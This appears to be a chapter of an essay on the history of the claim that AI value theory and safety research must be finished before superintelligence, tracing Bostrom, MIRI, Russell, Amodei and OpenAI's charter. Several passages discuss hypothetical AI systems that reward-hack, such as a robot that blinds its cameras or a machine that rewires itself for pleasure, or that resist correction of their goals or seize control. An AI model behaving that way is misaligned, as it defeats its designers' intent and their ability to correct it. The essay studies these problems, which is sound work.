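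Muehlhauser thought the slow step in Friendly AI research was turning philosophy into mathematics "without leaving anything out". He thought people were much worse at this than at turning mathematics into engineering, which they did fairly well. Participants in MIRI's workshops seemed to have done it for most of superrationality, Douglas Hofstadter's idea that players who know they all reason alike should cooperate, because whatever one decides, the others will decide too. Muehlhauser described the general problem by quoting the philosopher Peter Ludlow: "the technological curve is pulling away from the philosophy curve". He used Bostrom's phrase to support the content claim, whereas Bostrom's book uses it to introduce the priority claim.

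### Forerunners in 1997 and 2002

Bostrom had thought philosophy urgent for much longer. In *Predictions from Philosophy*, Bostrom (1997), then at the London School of Economics, proposed a new kind of philosophy aimed at prediction. He argued that fast technological progress "makes urgent many empirical questions" that philosophers could help to answer, and he wanted some first-class thinkers to become generalists and work on them full-time.

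One of Bostrom's examples was the Doomsday argument. Suppose one urn holds ten numbered balls and another holds a million, and nobody knows which is which. Someone draws ball number 7 from the left urn. If the odds were even beforehand, the chance that the left urn holds only ten balls is now about 99.999%. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie reasoned about people in the same way. Someone who is roughly the sixty-billionth human to be born should raise their estimate of the chance that only 100 billion people will ever live, and lower their estimate of the chance that many trillions will. Bostrom was no longer sure whether the argument failed. Whether it fails is partly a philosophical question, and the answer affects how long people should expect humanity to last.

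Superintelligence was another example. Bostrom thought there was more than a 50% chance that somebody would create it within 40 years, and that this gave its philosophy "practical urgency". He asked whether programmers could make a superintelligence good, whether it could outwit people who had taken strict precautions, and whether one superintelligence could control another. As a sample, he considered a machine that understands itself completely, can rewire itself however it likes, and gets pleasure from its makers as a reward for solving a physics problem. The machine will see that it can switch on the pleasure directly and will lose interest in physics. He concluded that such a machine needs a goal outside itself.

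In 1997, however, Bostrom wanted answers mainly so that people could see what was coming and make better decisions. He did not say that philosophers had to finish before superintelligence arrived, or suggest leaving the old questions until later. He thought some of them had become more important, such as whether a computer can be conscious and whether a person would survive having their brain scanned, destroyed and simulated on a computer. People's answers would influence whether they used such technologies, and so shape the future. He came closest to his later advice at the end, where he told readers that the best thing they could do for the world might be to make their work relevant to transhumanism, the movement for improving human beings through technology.

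Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, about ways humanity could permanently ruin its future, added the idea that the order of inventions matters. It argued that people should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones so that the protection arrives first, a policy Bostrom called differential technological development.

In *Superintelligence* he defended this policy against the objection that slowing research is futile because somebody else will do it anyway. He observed that scientists almost never use this argument against an increase in their own funding, although it would apply equally well. His main reply was that even if people eventually develop every important technology, it still matters who develops it, when, and in what circumstances.

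Like Yudkowsky in 2001, Bostrom saw a reason for superintelligence to come before nanotechnology, because it could protect people from nanotechnology's dangers. With made-up risks of 20% for superintelligence and 10% for nanotechnology, the total risk is 20% if superintelligence comes first, but 28% if nanotechnology does, because people then face both risks. But he added that the risk from superintelligence would probably fall over several decades, partly because researchers would have longer to work out how to control it. This gave him a reason for delay that was missing from Yudkowsky's 2000 plan. Delaying superintelligence, like finishing the theory sooner, makes it more likely that researchers will know how to control it before it arrives.

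### The argument of the last chapter

The last chapter of the book is called "Crunch time". Its opening section, "Philosophy with a deadline", begins with a joke from a colleague of Bostrom's, who liked to say that the Fields Medal, the highest honor in mathematics, shows that the winner was capable of accomplishing something important "and that he didn't."

Bostrom thought this was harsh but partly true. A discovery often just makes information available sooner, because somebody else would have found it eventually. Its value is then the value of the time gained, which may be much less than the value of the information itself. A mathematician may show great skill by being the first to solve a famous problem, but if others would soon have solved it, the world has probably gained little. Bostrom also wanted to compare that gain with what the mathematician could have done by working on something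 else. He thought that in some cases the medal might indicate "a life spent solving the wrong problem".

He allowed that having an answer slightly sooner can be very valuable if people use it at once, either for a practical purpose or as a basis for further theory. But if its only use is in further theory, the gain is large only when that theory is both important and urgent.

The same criticism applied to academic philosophy. Bostrom granted that some questions are worth answering for their own sake, and that the world would arguably be less glorious if nobody studied metaphysics or cosmology. But he expected a superintelligence, or even moderately enhanced humans, to answer such questions better than anyone alive. So a person who cares about these questions has a reason to postpone them and help make sure that humanity has "competent successors" to take them up.

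Bostrom limited this advice in a note at the back of the book. He suggested only that, at the margin, some of the best minds might want to change subjects once they realized that machines could soon outdo them. He did not suggest that nobody should do pure mathematics or philosophy, and he thought it was probably very good that some people could follow their curiosity without regard to usefulness.

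Bostrom then argued that those people should choose important problems that are also urgent, meaning ones whose solutions are "needed prior to the intelligence explosion." They should avoid problems whose solutions would do harm, for example by speeding up AI more than they help control it. They should prefer work that would help in many scenarios, and problems on which a little extra effort makes a large difference. Encouraging kindness is important, urgent and almost certainly good, but he thought a few more people would make little difference without a breakthrough idea.

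Bostrom thought two kinds of work met these standards best, strategic analysis and building up a group of able people and well-informed donors. The strategic analysis was especially to search for what he called crucial considerations, ideas that could show an apparently helpful project to be useless or harmful. He placed technical safety work further down, among several more specific measures. So despite the title of the chapter's first section, Bostrom does not direct philosophers straight to the theory of value, although he did say that the search for crucial considerations had to cover moral as well as factual questions. More recent advice contains even less philosophy. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centers and chip production across democratic countries, and building AI tools that help people make decisions together.

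Some readers questioned Bostrom's preference for work that helps in many scenarios. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 29*, one pointed out that a project can be the best bet on average even if it helps in only a few scenarios. The same reader suggested a better defense of the preference, that people tend to overestimate the good their projects will do and underestimate the harm. Bostrom did not make this argument, but it fits a field in which people trying to make AI safe may also speed up its development.

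### What an earlier answer is worth

Bostrom gave no formula, but his argument fits in one line. Suppose that extra work produces an answer at time *a* instead of the later time *b*, and that the intelligence explosion comes at an unknown time *T*. Let *S* be the stake, meaning how much better things go if people have the answer when the explosion begins than if they do not. Then

gain = *S* × P(*a* < *T* < *b*),

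where P(*a* < *T* < *b*) is the probability that the explosion comes between the two dates. If it comes before *a*, the answer is too late even with the extra work. If it comes after *b*, people would have had the answer in time anyway.

Suppose the work brings an answer five years earlier, and there is a 10% chance that an intelligence explosion comes during those five years. If having the answer by then would raise humanity's chance of a good future by 20 percentage points, the work raises that chance by a tenth as much, or 2 points.

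Some questions, such as what the world is fundamentally made of, have no deadline, and people who answer them late lose only the years of knowing. Suppose the answer to such a question is equally valuable every year and civilization lasts another million years. Getting the answer five years sooner then gains one part in 200,000 of its total value. A question with a deadline would be the better choice even if answering it in time were worth only one ten-thousandth of that total. The example uses invented numbers, but it shows how Bostrom could call the eternal questions important and still advise people to postpone them.

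The argument holds even if the date is unknown. If the explosion is equally likely to come in each of the next fifty years, each year has a 2% chance, and getting an answer five years sooner anywhere in that period raises the chance of having it in time by 10 percentage points. If everyone knew that the explosion would come in 2100, moving an answer from 2040 to 2035 would gain nothing. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) drew the related conclusion that, other things being equal, people should prefer to work early, and on the risks that might come early, because they do not know when they will face each one.

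Work that also speeds up AI is worth less. With the same 2% a year, an answer that takes thirty years has a 40% chance of arriving in time. Work that cuts this to twenty-five years raises the chance to 50%. But if the same work also brings the explosion two years closer, the chance is only 46%, and if it brings it more than five years closer, people would have been better off without the work. Christiano raised the same trade-off when he asked Dai how much more a policy must speed up safety work than AI. The formula also assumes that the answer is correct and that whoever builds the machine uses it. If the chance of both is only one in four, a gain of a tenth of the stake falls to a fortieth.

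The priority claim presupposes at least a weak form of the ordering claim, that having the right theory before the explosion is worth much more than having it afterwards. If people could easily repair a machine's values after the explosion, having the theory beforehand would matter little, so *S* would be small and the question would hardly have a deadline. The priority claim does not require the full ordering claim, that building the machine without a finished theory means disaster.

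Bostrom had argued for the ordering claim earlier in the book. A programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness must define happiness in terms the program can use, and a simple AI may be unable to represent anything so complicated. By the time an AI easily understands what people mean, it may resist changes to its goals, like the car-painting AI in the Singularity Institute's example. Bostrom therefore concluded that programmers cannot put off the problem until then. Anyone who thinks AI systems will let people correct them should give *S* a lower value and find the last chapter's advice less convincing.

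### How much philosophy the deadline covers

Two chapters earlier, Bostrom explained why it would be nearly hopeless to try to answer every open question in ethics by this deadline. Like Dai, he pointed to disagreement among philosophers, and like Yudkowsky, he thought people today very likely hold some badly mistaken moral beliefs, as people in every past age did.

Knowing the right theory would not be enough either. Hedonism, which says only pleasure is good and only pain is bad, is about as simple as a moral theory can be. But its supporters would still have to decide whether some kinds of pleasure count for more, how to weigh intensity against duration, whether two exact copies of a brain state contain twice the pleasure of one, and how to add up pleasure across an infinite population. Bostrom thought a wrong answer to any of these questions could be catastrophic.

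Bostrom's proposed solution was indirect normativity, which means giving the AI a procedure for finding the right values instead of a list of them. He based it on what he called the principle of epistemic deference, which says that people should defer to a superintelligence whenever they can, because its beliefs would probably be more accurate than theirs on most topics. His main example was CEV, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better.

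Bostrom also considered telling the AI to do whatever is morally right and letting it work out what that is. Programmers would then not have to decide whose wishes count or when a majority may overrule a minority. But the result might be very bad for people. If hedonism turned out to be true, the AI might rebuild the whole reachable universe to produce as much pleasure as possible, and human brains are not an efficient way to do that. Bostrom said he would prefer to set aside the Milky Way for people and animals and let the AI convert the other hundred billion galaxies. Anyone who agrees with him has to decide, before switching the AI on, that it should not follow morality at any cost, so choosing a procedure still involves some moral philosophy.

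Indirect normativity removes the deadline for most other philosophical questions. The AI can work out later whether higher pleasures count for more, for example, so a philosopher who answers that first does little for the world. But the AI also needs a theory of knowledge and a theory of how to make decisions before it can begin working out anything else.

Bostrom doubted that people could settle the foundations of knowledge in time for the first seed AI, but this did not worry him greatly, because AIs that start from different reasonable assumptions should reach much the same conclusions once they have enough evidence. Extreme assumptions are the danger. An AI that starts by giving zero probability to an infinite universe will never come to believe in one, whatever astronomers find, yet it might be competent enough in other ways to take over the world.

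Bostrom thought mistakes about decision-making would be harder to undo. An AI that gives in to blackmail may realize only after being threatened that a reputation for refusing would have deterred the threat. Programmers could tell the AI to find and adopt the decision theory that people would choose after long thought. But it would need some decision theory to conduct the search, and a bad one might lead it to rewrite itself irreversibly in the meantime. One possible remedy was to start the AI with a deliberately simple theory that ignores exotic cases. He wrote that whether this would work was an open research question.

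Bostrom hoped that an imperfect superintelligence with sound foundations would gradually repair itself, so people would need to get the starting conditions only approximately right. This is a much lower standard than the one Dai had thought no team could meet, and it leaves philosophers fewer problems to solve. But nobody knows how accurate the starting conditions must be, and a team cannot find out by trial and error if the first failure is permanent.

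Even the shorter list includes ideas that are hard to make precise. CEV depends on phrases such as "more the people we wished we were", which Bostrom said were far from anything programmers could write in code. He suggested that an AI with a normal adult's command of language might grasp what they mean. Language models now have that command, so this part of the problem looks easier than it did in 2014, but getting a system to act on the intended meaning is a separate problem.

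### Mathematicians, violinists and the timing of work

LessWrong readers took up the Fields Medal joke that same year under the post *2014 fields medals and nevanlinna prize anounced*. One called Bostrom "at best misguided". This reader then added the passage in which Bostrom says people could postpone the eternal questions, but still thought he wrongly treated the two kinds of work as interchangeable.

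A brilliant geometer may well be a mediocre strategist, which would reduce the gain from changing fields. Suppose a mathematician who switches brings an urgent answer forward by only one month instead of five years. At 2% a year, the gain is about one part in 600 of the stake. That is a sixtieth of the earlier figure, but still far more than one part in 200,000. A poor fit therefore weakens the case for Bostrom's advice but doesn't necessarily reverse it. Staying in mathematics would be better if the mathematician contributed nothing to the new field, or made AI arrive sooner by joining it.

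Another reader in that discussion defended mathematical research by arguing that it generates positive feedback. Bostrom's exception for building blocks partly covers this, but applying it requires people to tell which results will lead to urgent work, and often they cannot. MIRI itself relied on mathematical logic, which grew out of questions about the foundations of mathematics that had no deadline.

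Readers of *Superintelligence 29* disagreed more about values. One asked whether the violinists on the Titanic should have stopped playing and tried to save more lives, and what they should have done if each could have saved thousands of Titanics. The Titanic comparison favors Bostrom because everyone now knows the ship was sinking and there was little time. In 2014 nobody knew whether there was a similar emergency, or whether a mathematician who stopped work would save anyone. Another reader thought engineers would be more useful than Fields medallists if time was short. A third thought philosophy lagged so far behind the other sciences that an ideal world dictator would slow them all down until it caught up.

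One commenter agreed with Bostrom in general but expected safety research to run into diminishing returns, because human-level AI was probably still some way off. This is partly a question of when to do the work. A paper on that question, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014), appeared on 4 July 2014, the day after the book came out in Britain. It looked at several reasons why an hour's work may be worth more in one decade than in another.

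One reason to wait is that people are nearsighted about the future, so those who work on a distant risk may prepare for the wrong version of it. Amodei had raised the same worry when he said the bomb might look quite different from what researchers imagined. Other reasons favor starting early. A field's direction is easier to change before many people have committed to it. People who improve their skills early have longer to use them. Someone who spends a year persuading two others to work on the problem for a decade turns one year of work into twenty. And some research has to proceed in steps, as Yudkowsky had also argued.

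Ord concluded that over the next decade people should do more to set the field's direction, improve themselves and help the field grow, and leave more of the research on particular risks until later. This corrects a simple reading of the formula, because *a* is the date when an answer arrives, not the date when somebody works on it. Recruiting may bring that date forward even though it doesn't answer the question itself, whereas research done too early may have no effect on it. Bostrom largely agreed. He also wanted to begin with strategy and capacity, and expected early gains in both to compound.

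A plan of this kind works only if enough time remains after the first decade. Bostrom now writes on his website that the birth of superintelligence is "presumably not very far off". If he is right, people who followed Ord's timetable have far fewer years for the research than they expected, and Ord's argument that some of it should be done early, because it has to proceed in steps, deserved more weight. This was harder to see in 2014, when many AI researchers thought the whole problem was decades or centuries away.

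### Mathematics in 2026

Bostrom argued for postponing the eternal questions because he predicted that better minds would take them over. This has begun to happen in mathematics, without a superintelligence. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that an OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In October OpenAI posted manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. Some of the most famous problems, including P versus NP, were still open at the end of that month.

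The Kakeya conjecture illustrates Bostrom's way of valuing discoveries. It is about how little room one needs to turn a needle around. Mathematicians proved it in three dimensions in 2025. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved a result that implies the conjecture in every dimension, as the company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. If the models did not need the human proof, that proof brought the three-dimensional answer forward by less than two years. If they did need it, it also helped bring the later result forward and was worth more.

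Machines build on human work. A committee of outside experts accepted OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, a central theory in particle physics, is mathematically well defined. But in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, published in November 2026, Douglas, Gross and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests. If most people in such fields had changed subject in 2014, the machines would have had less to build on. This is a reason against most researchers leaving pure research, but not against Bostrom's narrower suggestion that a few of the best minds should leave.

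The most direct challenge to his way of counting came in September 2026, when twenty-five Fields medallists, including Terence Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of mathematics, understanding. They thought AI companies were harming the subject by treating famous problems as a benchmark. Bostrom had made a similar complaint about mathematicians, suspecting that the allure of some problems "consisted primarily in being famously difficult to solve."

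If the medallists are right about the goal, people cannot delegate all of mathematics to machines. A machine can produce a proof, but somebody has to study it before anyone understands why the theorem is true. Bostrom's formula measures a discovery only by when the information arrives. He acknowledged in a note that some research is worthwhile because it educates or uplifts the people who do it, but he treated this as a side benefit, while the medallists regard something close to it as the main purpose.

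This does not give mathematics a deadline of its own, because people could study a machine's proof in 2040 as well as in 2027, as long as some are still trained to follow it. But if young mathematicians stop learning the subject because machines are better at it, the delay could become permanent. Bostrom's comparison between questions that can wait and questions that cannot would then leave out that loss.

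The advances in mathematics also provide little evidence about the questions that Bostrom wanted people to answer before the explosion. Mathematicians can learn from a machine they do not trust because they can check its proofs, often with a computer, but there is no comparable test for a machine's theory of what people should value. Bostrom had also wanted people to spend the time they saved on the urgent problems, and he now writes on his website that they mostly spent the intervening years "on the couch munching potato chips".

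## 2014 to 2022: how the argument reached scientists, companies and the press

When *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, maybe six people were working full time on how to control a superintelligent machine, Bostrom told Miles in *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*. He said a sane and well-organized humanity would postpone superintelligence until it knew how to build one safely, and might then wait another generation or two in case it had overlooked a flaw. This is the ordering claim in full, but Bostrom did not think people were able to pause. He worried that the control problem "will not be solved by the time someone builds an AI", and hoped his book would bring more researchers to it.

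Within a year, well-known physicists, technology executives and AI researchers were discussing the problem in public. Most who agreed with Bostrom that the problem was serious made a weaker claim than his, that research on it should begin now.

### The book and the press

Two months before the book appeared, Stephen Hawking had already made the case to readers of The Independent in *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, which he wrote with the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. They said that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". They argued that if aliens announced that they would arrive in a few decades, people would not just promise to leave the lights on, yet this was more or less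 how people were treating AI.

This claim is weaker than the ordering claim, since people can learn to avoid a risk while they build the machine. The physicists and Russell credited Good with the idea of repeated self-improvement and the writer Vernor Vinge with the word "singularity". They named MIRI among the few institutes doing serious research, but did not credit it with the argument.

Bostrom's book became a New York Times best-seller. The philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit considered it important. Elon Musk wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and Bill Gates said he could not see how anyone thought there was no problem. In *The Doomsday Invention*, the New Yorker's profile of Bostrom, Khatchadourian (2015) observed that people who saw no problem tended to work in AI.

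Khatchadourian retold the fable that opens the book. Some sparrows decide to raise an owl to protect and advise them. They expect an owl egg to be hard to find, so they put off learning to tame owls until they have one. Bostrom leaves the story unfinished. Khatchadourian explained that Bostrom feared solving the control problem "will require more time than solving A.I. does." This is only the premise about time, not the whole ordering claim.

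The profile credits Good and Wiener by name. It also mentions the Singularity Institute, but doesn't name Yudkowsky, its main founder, describing him only as a former member of an online discussion group. A reader would still have learned that Bostrom was building on ideas from the fringes of academia.

Bostrom also explained the advice in his last chapter to Khatchadourian with an analogy. Someone digging a subway line with a shovel, who knows that a bulldozer will arrive tomorrow, might do better to put up a signpost so that the machine digs in the right place. The analogy assumes that the bulldozer will arrive soon; if it might take a century, somebody should probably keep digging.

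### Puerto Rico and the open letter

AI researchers had considered the subject once before, in 2008 and 2009, when their main professional association, the AAAI, ran a panel on the long-term future of AI that met at Asilomar in California. Most participants doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen. Bart Selman, a Cornell professor who co-organized the meeting, told Khatchadourian that the general attitude was "This is interesting, but it's all academic". But David McAllester, who led the group on long-term questions, was uncomfortable saying that people were 99% certain to be safe for fifty years.

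In January 2015 Selman spoke at a second meeting, in Puerto Rico, where the mood was different. The Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit that Tegmark had helped to found, organized it. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) reproduces the program, which included a session on whether "friendly AI" was possible, feasible or likely, titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" The speakers were Bostrom, Selman, Musk and Tallinn, who also helped to pay for the conference. Yudkowsky and Legg, who had disagreed in 2008 about whether there would be time to finish the theory, were on the panel. Hibbard, Hanson, Christiano, Steinhardt, Muehlhauser and Ord are in the group photograph.

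People who had disputed the argument for years on mailing lists and LessWrong were now discussing it with leading researchers from universities and companies. *Slides online from "The Future of AI"*, a LessWrong post, welcomed the meeting as a sign of "AI risk concerns going mainstream". But the slides don't show who persuaded whom, because the participants had agreed not to repeat one another's remarks without permission. The technology had also changed since Asilomar, along with the arguments. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data, had begun to beat older methods at recognizing speech and images.

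The meeting led to an open letter, which *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) announced on 11 January. More than 11,000 people eventually signed it. The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Future of Life Institute, 2015), calls research on making AI robust and beneficial "both important and timely" and says that people can pursue some of it today. It doesn't contain the ordering claim or a deadline, and it names only the AAAI panel as a forerunner.

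The letter's requests were modest enough that people who disagreed widely about AI could sign it. Yudkowsky and Bostrom signed, and so did Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, who dismissed the fear of intelligent machines as a "Frankenstein complex". The signatures are good evidence that many AI researchers thought safety research was respectable, but not that they thought it had to be finished before anyone built AGI.

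In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) described the work that the letter recommended. They compared long-term research to home insurance, which people buy without expecting a fire. Likewise, they argued, a "non-negligible" chance of building AI that surpasses people at most mental work is enough to justify a modest investment. They added that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

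The comparison supports spending some money on research, but not the ordering claim, which is more like telling people to stay out of the house until it is fireproof. Insurance also pays out reliably after a fire, whereas safety research may produce nothing useful.

Russell and colleagues cited Good, Bostrom and MIRI, and restated much of the institute's concern in the terms of software engineering. Verification was the question "Did I build the system right?" and validity was "Did I build the right system?" This distinction is close to the one Yudkowsky had drawn in 2006 between technical and philosophical failures. Control was the question "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" The Singularity Institute had argued that people could fix an AI's goals only if its designers had prepared for correction from the start. Russell and colleagues treated the question as open, and thought research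 on machines that accept correction looked feasible and useful.

They also included some of MIRI's more abstract problems. For example, a self-improving AI might try to prove that its next version will be safe before switching to it. But Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot, in the obvious way, establish the reliability of another system like itself. Nobody knew whether there was a way around this. Mainstream researchers had now endorsed a list that included such problems alongside self-driving cars and unemployment, but the list did not claim that everything depended on solving them in time.

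Popular accounts kept a little more of the urgency. Futurism's *What is AI?* reports that most AI researchers at the Puerto Rico conference guessed that human-level AI would arrive before 2060. It concludes that since the safety research might take decades, "it is prudent to start it now." Yudkowsky had concluded in 2006 that people had to start early and that they had to finish before AGI, but mainly the first conclusion spread.

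### Too early to be useful?

Andrew Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars, which *Superintelligence 29* quotes at length, was the best-known reply to all this. Ng had a technical reason for thinking human-level AI was far off. Translation programs had been trained on nearly all the text that exists in both English and Chinese, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, but still translated much worse than people. He inferred that people learn very differently and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. He was more worried about machines taking jobs.

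Ng was right about how people learn, but his inference was weak because machines did not need to learn the way people do. Language models now translate between English and Chinese very well, after training on even more text than the programs he had in mind.

Other experts also underestimated how fast AI would progress. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT said that describing the content of an image would take another cycle of basic research, lasting at least twenty years. A month later, Google announced a neural network that could write captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio replied that the network merely made associations and did not understand the picture. Etzioni told Khatchadourian that nobody responsible would predict anything remotely like AI within five to ten years. He accepted that the field would one day have to face profound philosophical questions,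 but thought it was too soon to do so productively.

These mistakes support the reply to Ng that the moment when safety work becomes feasible may pass unnoticed or come too late. As a remedy, the same commenter suggested that researchers who thought the work premature could say in advance what would change their minds, such as an AI passing a particular test of human-like performance or experts forecasting AGI within a certain number of years.

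The proposal to set an alarm is sensible, and Ng would have given up very little by accepting it. But an alarm that goes off ten years before AGI is too late if the safety research takes twenty. Anyone setting the alarm would have to estimate how long the research would take, and nobody had a good estimate.

Bostrom heard a different objection when he spoke at the Royal Society in London. A man in the audience said that people could not control even basic computer worms and should expect to work with AI, or for it, but not necessarily to contain it. Bostrom answered that people tended to think the problem was either hopeless or so easy that it would solve itself, and that both views implied nobody had to make any effort now. His own advice makes sense only if the problem lies somewhere in between, where extra work could determine whether people have an answer in time. He did not show that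 it does, but neither camp had ruled it out.

### Bostrom in Phoenix

In 2016 Bostrom spoke at AAAI's annual conference in Phoenix, where most of the audience were computer scientists. *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, 2016) describes the reaction. Some researchers complained on social media that the invitation gave Bostrom credibility he did not deserve. Etzioni got a laugh by pointing out that the talk contained no data, though he conceded that the subject made this unavoidable. Tom Dietterich, the association's president, doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen and asked what experiments could test the idea.

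Conitzer, an AI researcher at Duke University, thought the hostility came from the field's history. Researchers had twice promised too much and lost money and respect when they failed to deliver. They had recovered by working on narrow problems with measurable results, and learned to avoid anything that sounded like hype. This explains why they disliked the talk, but it is not evidence about whether Bostrom was right.

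Moshe Vardi of Rice University compared Bostrom's concerns to responding to the discovery of DNA's structure by dwelling on all the ways people could abuse it. Conitzer thought this an excellent point, since some present worries would turn out to be unfounded, but noted that it also implies there are dangers nobody has thought of yet. The history of biology partly supports Vardi. Biologists met to discuss the hazards of genetic research in 1975, also at Asilomar, twenty-two years after the discovery. By then they knew which experiments might be dangerous and still had time to agree on precautions. AI researchers could safely follow their example only if they have a similar amount of time to act after they recognize a danger.

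Conitzer described Bostrom as concerned with what people can do now to make superintelligence turn out well, which is not the ordering claim. He cited Bostrom's book but neither Good nor Yudkowsky. He also questioned the priority claim, doubting that people could "sidestep the eternal questions" while preparing for superintelligence. At a workshop in Phoenix, for example, Tegmark had asked a panel whether they would want a virtual assistant to be conscious, or able to feel pain. Nobody on the panel addressed the question about consciousness. Conitzer noted that even philosophers disagree about what such questions mean. One of philosophy's oldest problems does have a deadline if people need to know whether a machine can suffer before they build millions of them.

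Some machine-learning researchers objected to the book's picture of intelligence. They argued that the world is so complicated that forecasts soon lose precision, however powerful the computer, and that an intelligent agent responds to this uncertainty by holding back. On this view, a machine that turned the universe into paperclips in pursuit of one simple goal would be worse than people at something important, and so would not be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition. They may be right about the word, but a machine too foolish to count as superintelligent could still be good enough at science, strategy and persuasion to do enormous damage.

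They had a stronger objection to preparing so far in advance. In 1865 Jules Verne correctly imagined that people would travel to the Moon, but he had them fired from a giant gun. Safety rules for lunar travel written then would have been mostly about guns. Amodei and Legg had raised the same difficulty when they doubted that anyone could make an unknown machine safe. This objection applies more to detailed rules and designs than to general questions, such as how to tell whether a machine is doing what its owners want.

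Russell answered Ng in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He thought a better comparison was a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there. He argued that when to worry about a problem depends on both when it will arrive and how long a solution will take. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in fifty years, nobody would say it was too soon to work on it. This argument for starting early comes close to the ordering claim, because a defense has to be ready before the asteroid arrives. But nobody could predict AGI's arrival the way astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path.

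Russell credited both Wiener and Bostrom. He proposed building machines that try to satisfy people's preferences but are uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from what people do. Such a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off, since their wish to do so is evidence that it is making a mistake. In 2001, the Singularity Institute had proposed an AI that treats its goals as uncertain. Russell's version was easier for AI researchers to work on because he and his colleagues had expressed it in mathematics the field already used.

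### From Friendliness to accidents

By 2016 some of the people who had argued with the institute were writing about safety to an audience of machine-learning researchers. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) had six authors, including Steinhardt and Christiano. They wrote about "accidents", meaning unintended and harmful behavior that results from poor design. They thought talk of superintelligence could lead to needlessly speculative discussion, and chose problems that were "ready for experimentation today". They cited Bostrom and MIRI under the heading "Futurist Community" and described MIRI's work as more philosophical than their own.

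"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an office cleaning robot as its main example. If the robot's reward depends on seeing no mess, it may switch off its cameras. Bostrom's machine of 1997, which gives itself pleasure instead of doing physics, has much the same fault. A robot that has learned to clean offices may also be dangerous in a factory, because conditions there differ from those it was trained in. Yudkowsky's story about the neural network that learned to recognize cloudy weather instead of tanks illustrates the same problem.

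The robot may also knock over a vase if that is the quickest way across the room. Its designers could penalize it for breaking vases, but they cannot list everything it should leave alone. Amodei and colleagues considered a general penalty for changing the world. The simplest version measures the distance *d*(*s*<sub>now</sub>, *s*<sub>0</sub>) between the room's current state and its starting state. A robot with this penalty would also try to stop people from changing anything.

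A better version compares what happens when the robot acts with what would have happened had it done nothing, so the robot isn't held responsible for changes other people make. But doing nothing can be harmful, for instance when the robot is halfway through lifting a heavy box. The result also depends on how the designers describe the room, since a spinning fan can be described as always changing or always the same.

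Philosophers would recognize this as a question about what it means to be responsible for an outcome. Amodei and colleagues wanted to study it by testing imperfect answers on simple robots and seeing how those answers failed. This approach departs from the ordering claim, because nobody has to finish a theory first, and from the content claim, because much of the understanding comes from experiments.

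They thought such research would help with both small and large risks. That is plausible, but it assumes that what researchers learn from weak systems applies to strong ones. One experiment they suggested was to train a speech-recognition system that knows when it is likely to be wrong, and to test it on noisy recordings and unfamiliar accents. Researchers can vary noise and accents as much as they like. But in 2013 Yudkowsky had worried about the change from an AI that people can overrule to one that they cannot, which researchers could not test beforehand.

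Companies adopted part of the older language. OpenAI, founded in 2015 to build AGI for the benefit of everyone, published a charter that The Next Web (2018) covered on 10 April. The company was concerned that the last stage of AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions." OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. This would typically apply when the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

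In 2001 Yudkowsky wrote that work on Friendliness had to come before an AI passed human level. OpenAI's charter expresses the same worry about running out of time, but it describes the work as "precautions", which need only be "adequate". The charter does not mention philosophy, a proof or any earlier author. It also says that OpenAI must be at the forefront of AI capabilities to have any influence on safety. This is close to Legg's 2008 view that the first AGI matters most and that somebody careful should help build it.

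The promise was unusual for a company, but it would have been hard to apply. OpenAI did not define a project that shared its values, and rival companies are unlikely to agree on which of them is careful. Withdrawing would also end a race only if OpenAI had just one rival. Altman (2026) does not repeat the promise in *Our principles*. He expects periods when OpenAI must work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further", which is closer to the ordering claim, applied one stage at a time.

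### MIRI's own verdict

In 2017 MIRI changed direction and began a program of mostly secret research into how to build AI that people could align without relying on gradient descent, the method of gradual adjustment that trains neural networks. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the program had "largely failed", and that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong.

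Part of the reason was time. Soares wrote that AI alignment "is working under a deadline", and that researchers who are moving too slowly should give up and try something with a real chance of shaping the first AGI. In 2008 Yudkowsky had told people to forget how little time they had, because having little time would not make the problem easier. The two statements are compatible, since a deadline can be a good reason to abandon an approach that cannot produce a solution in time without changing what a solution must achieve.

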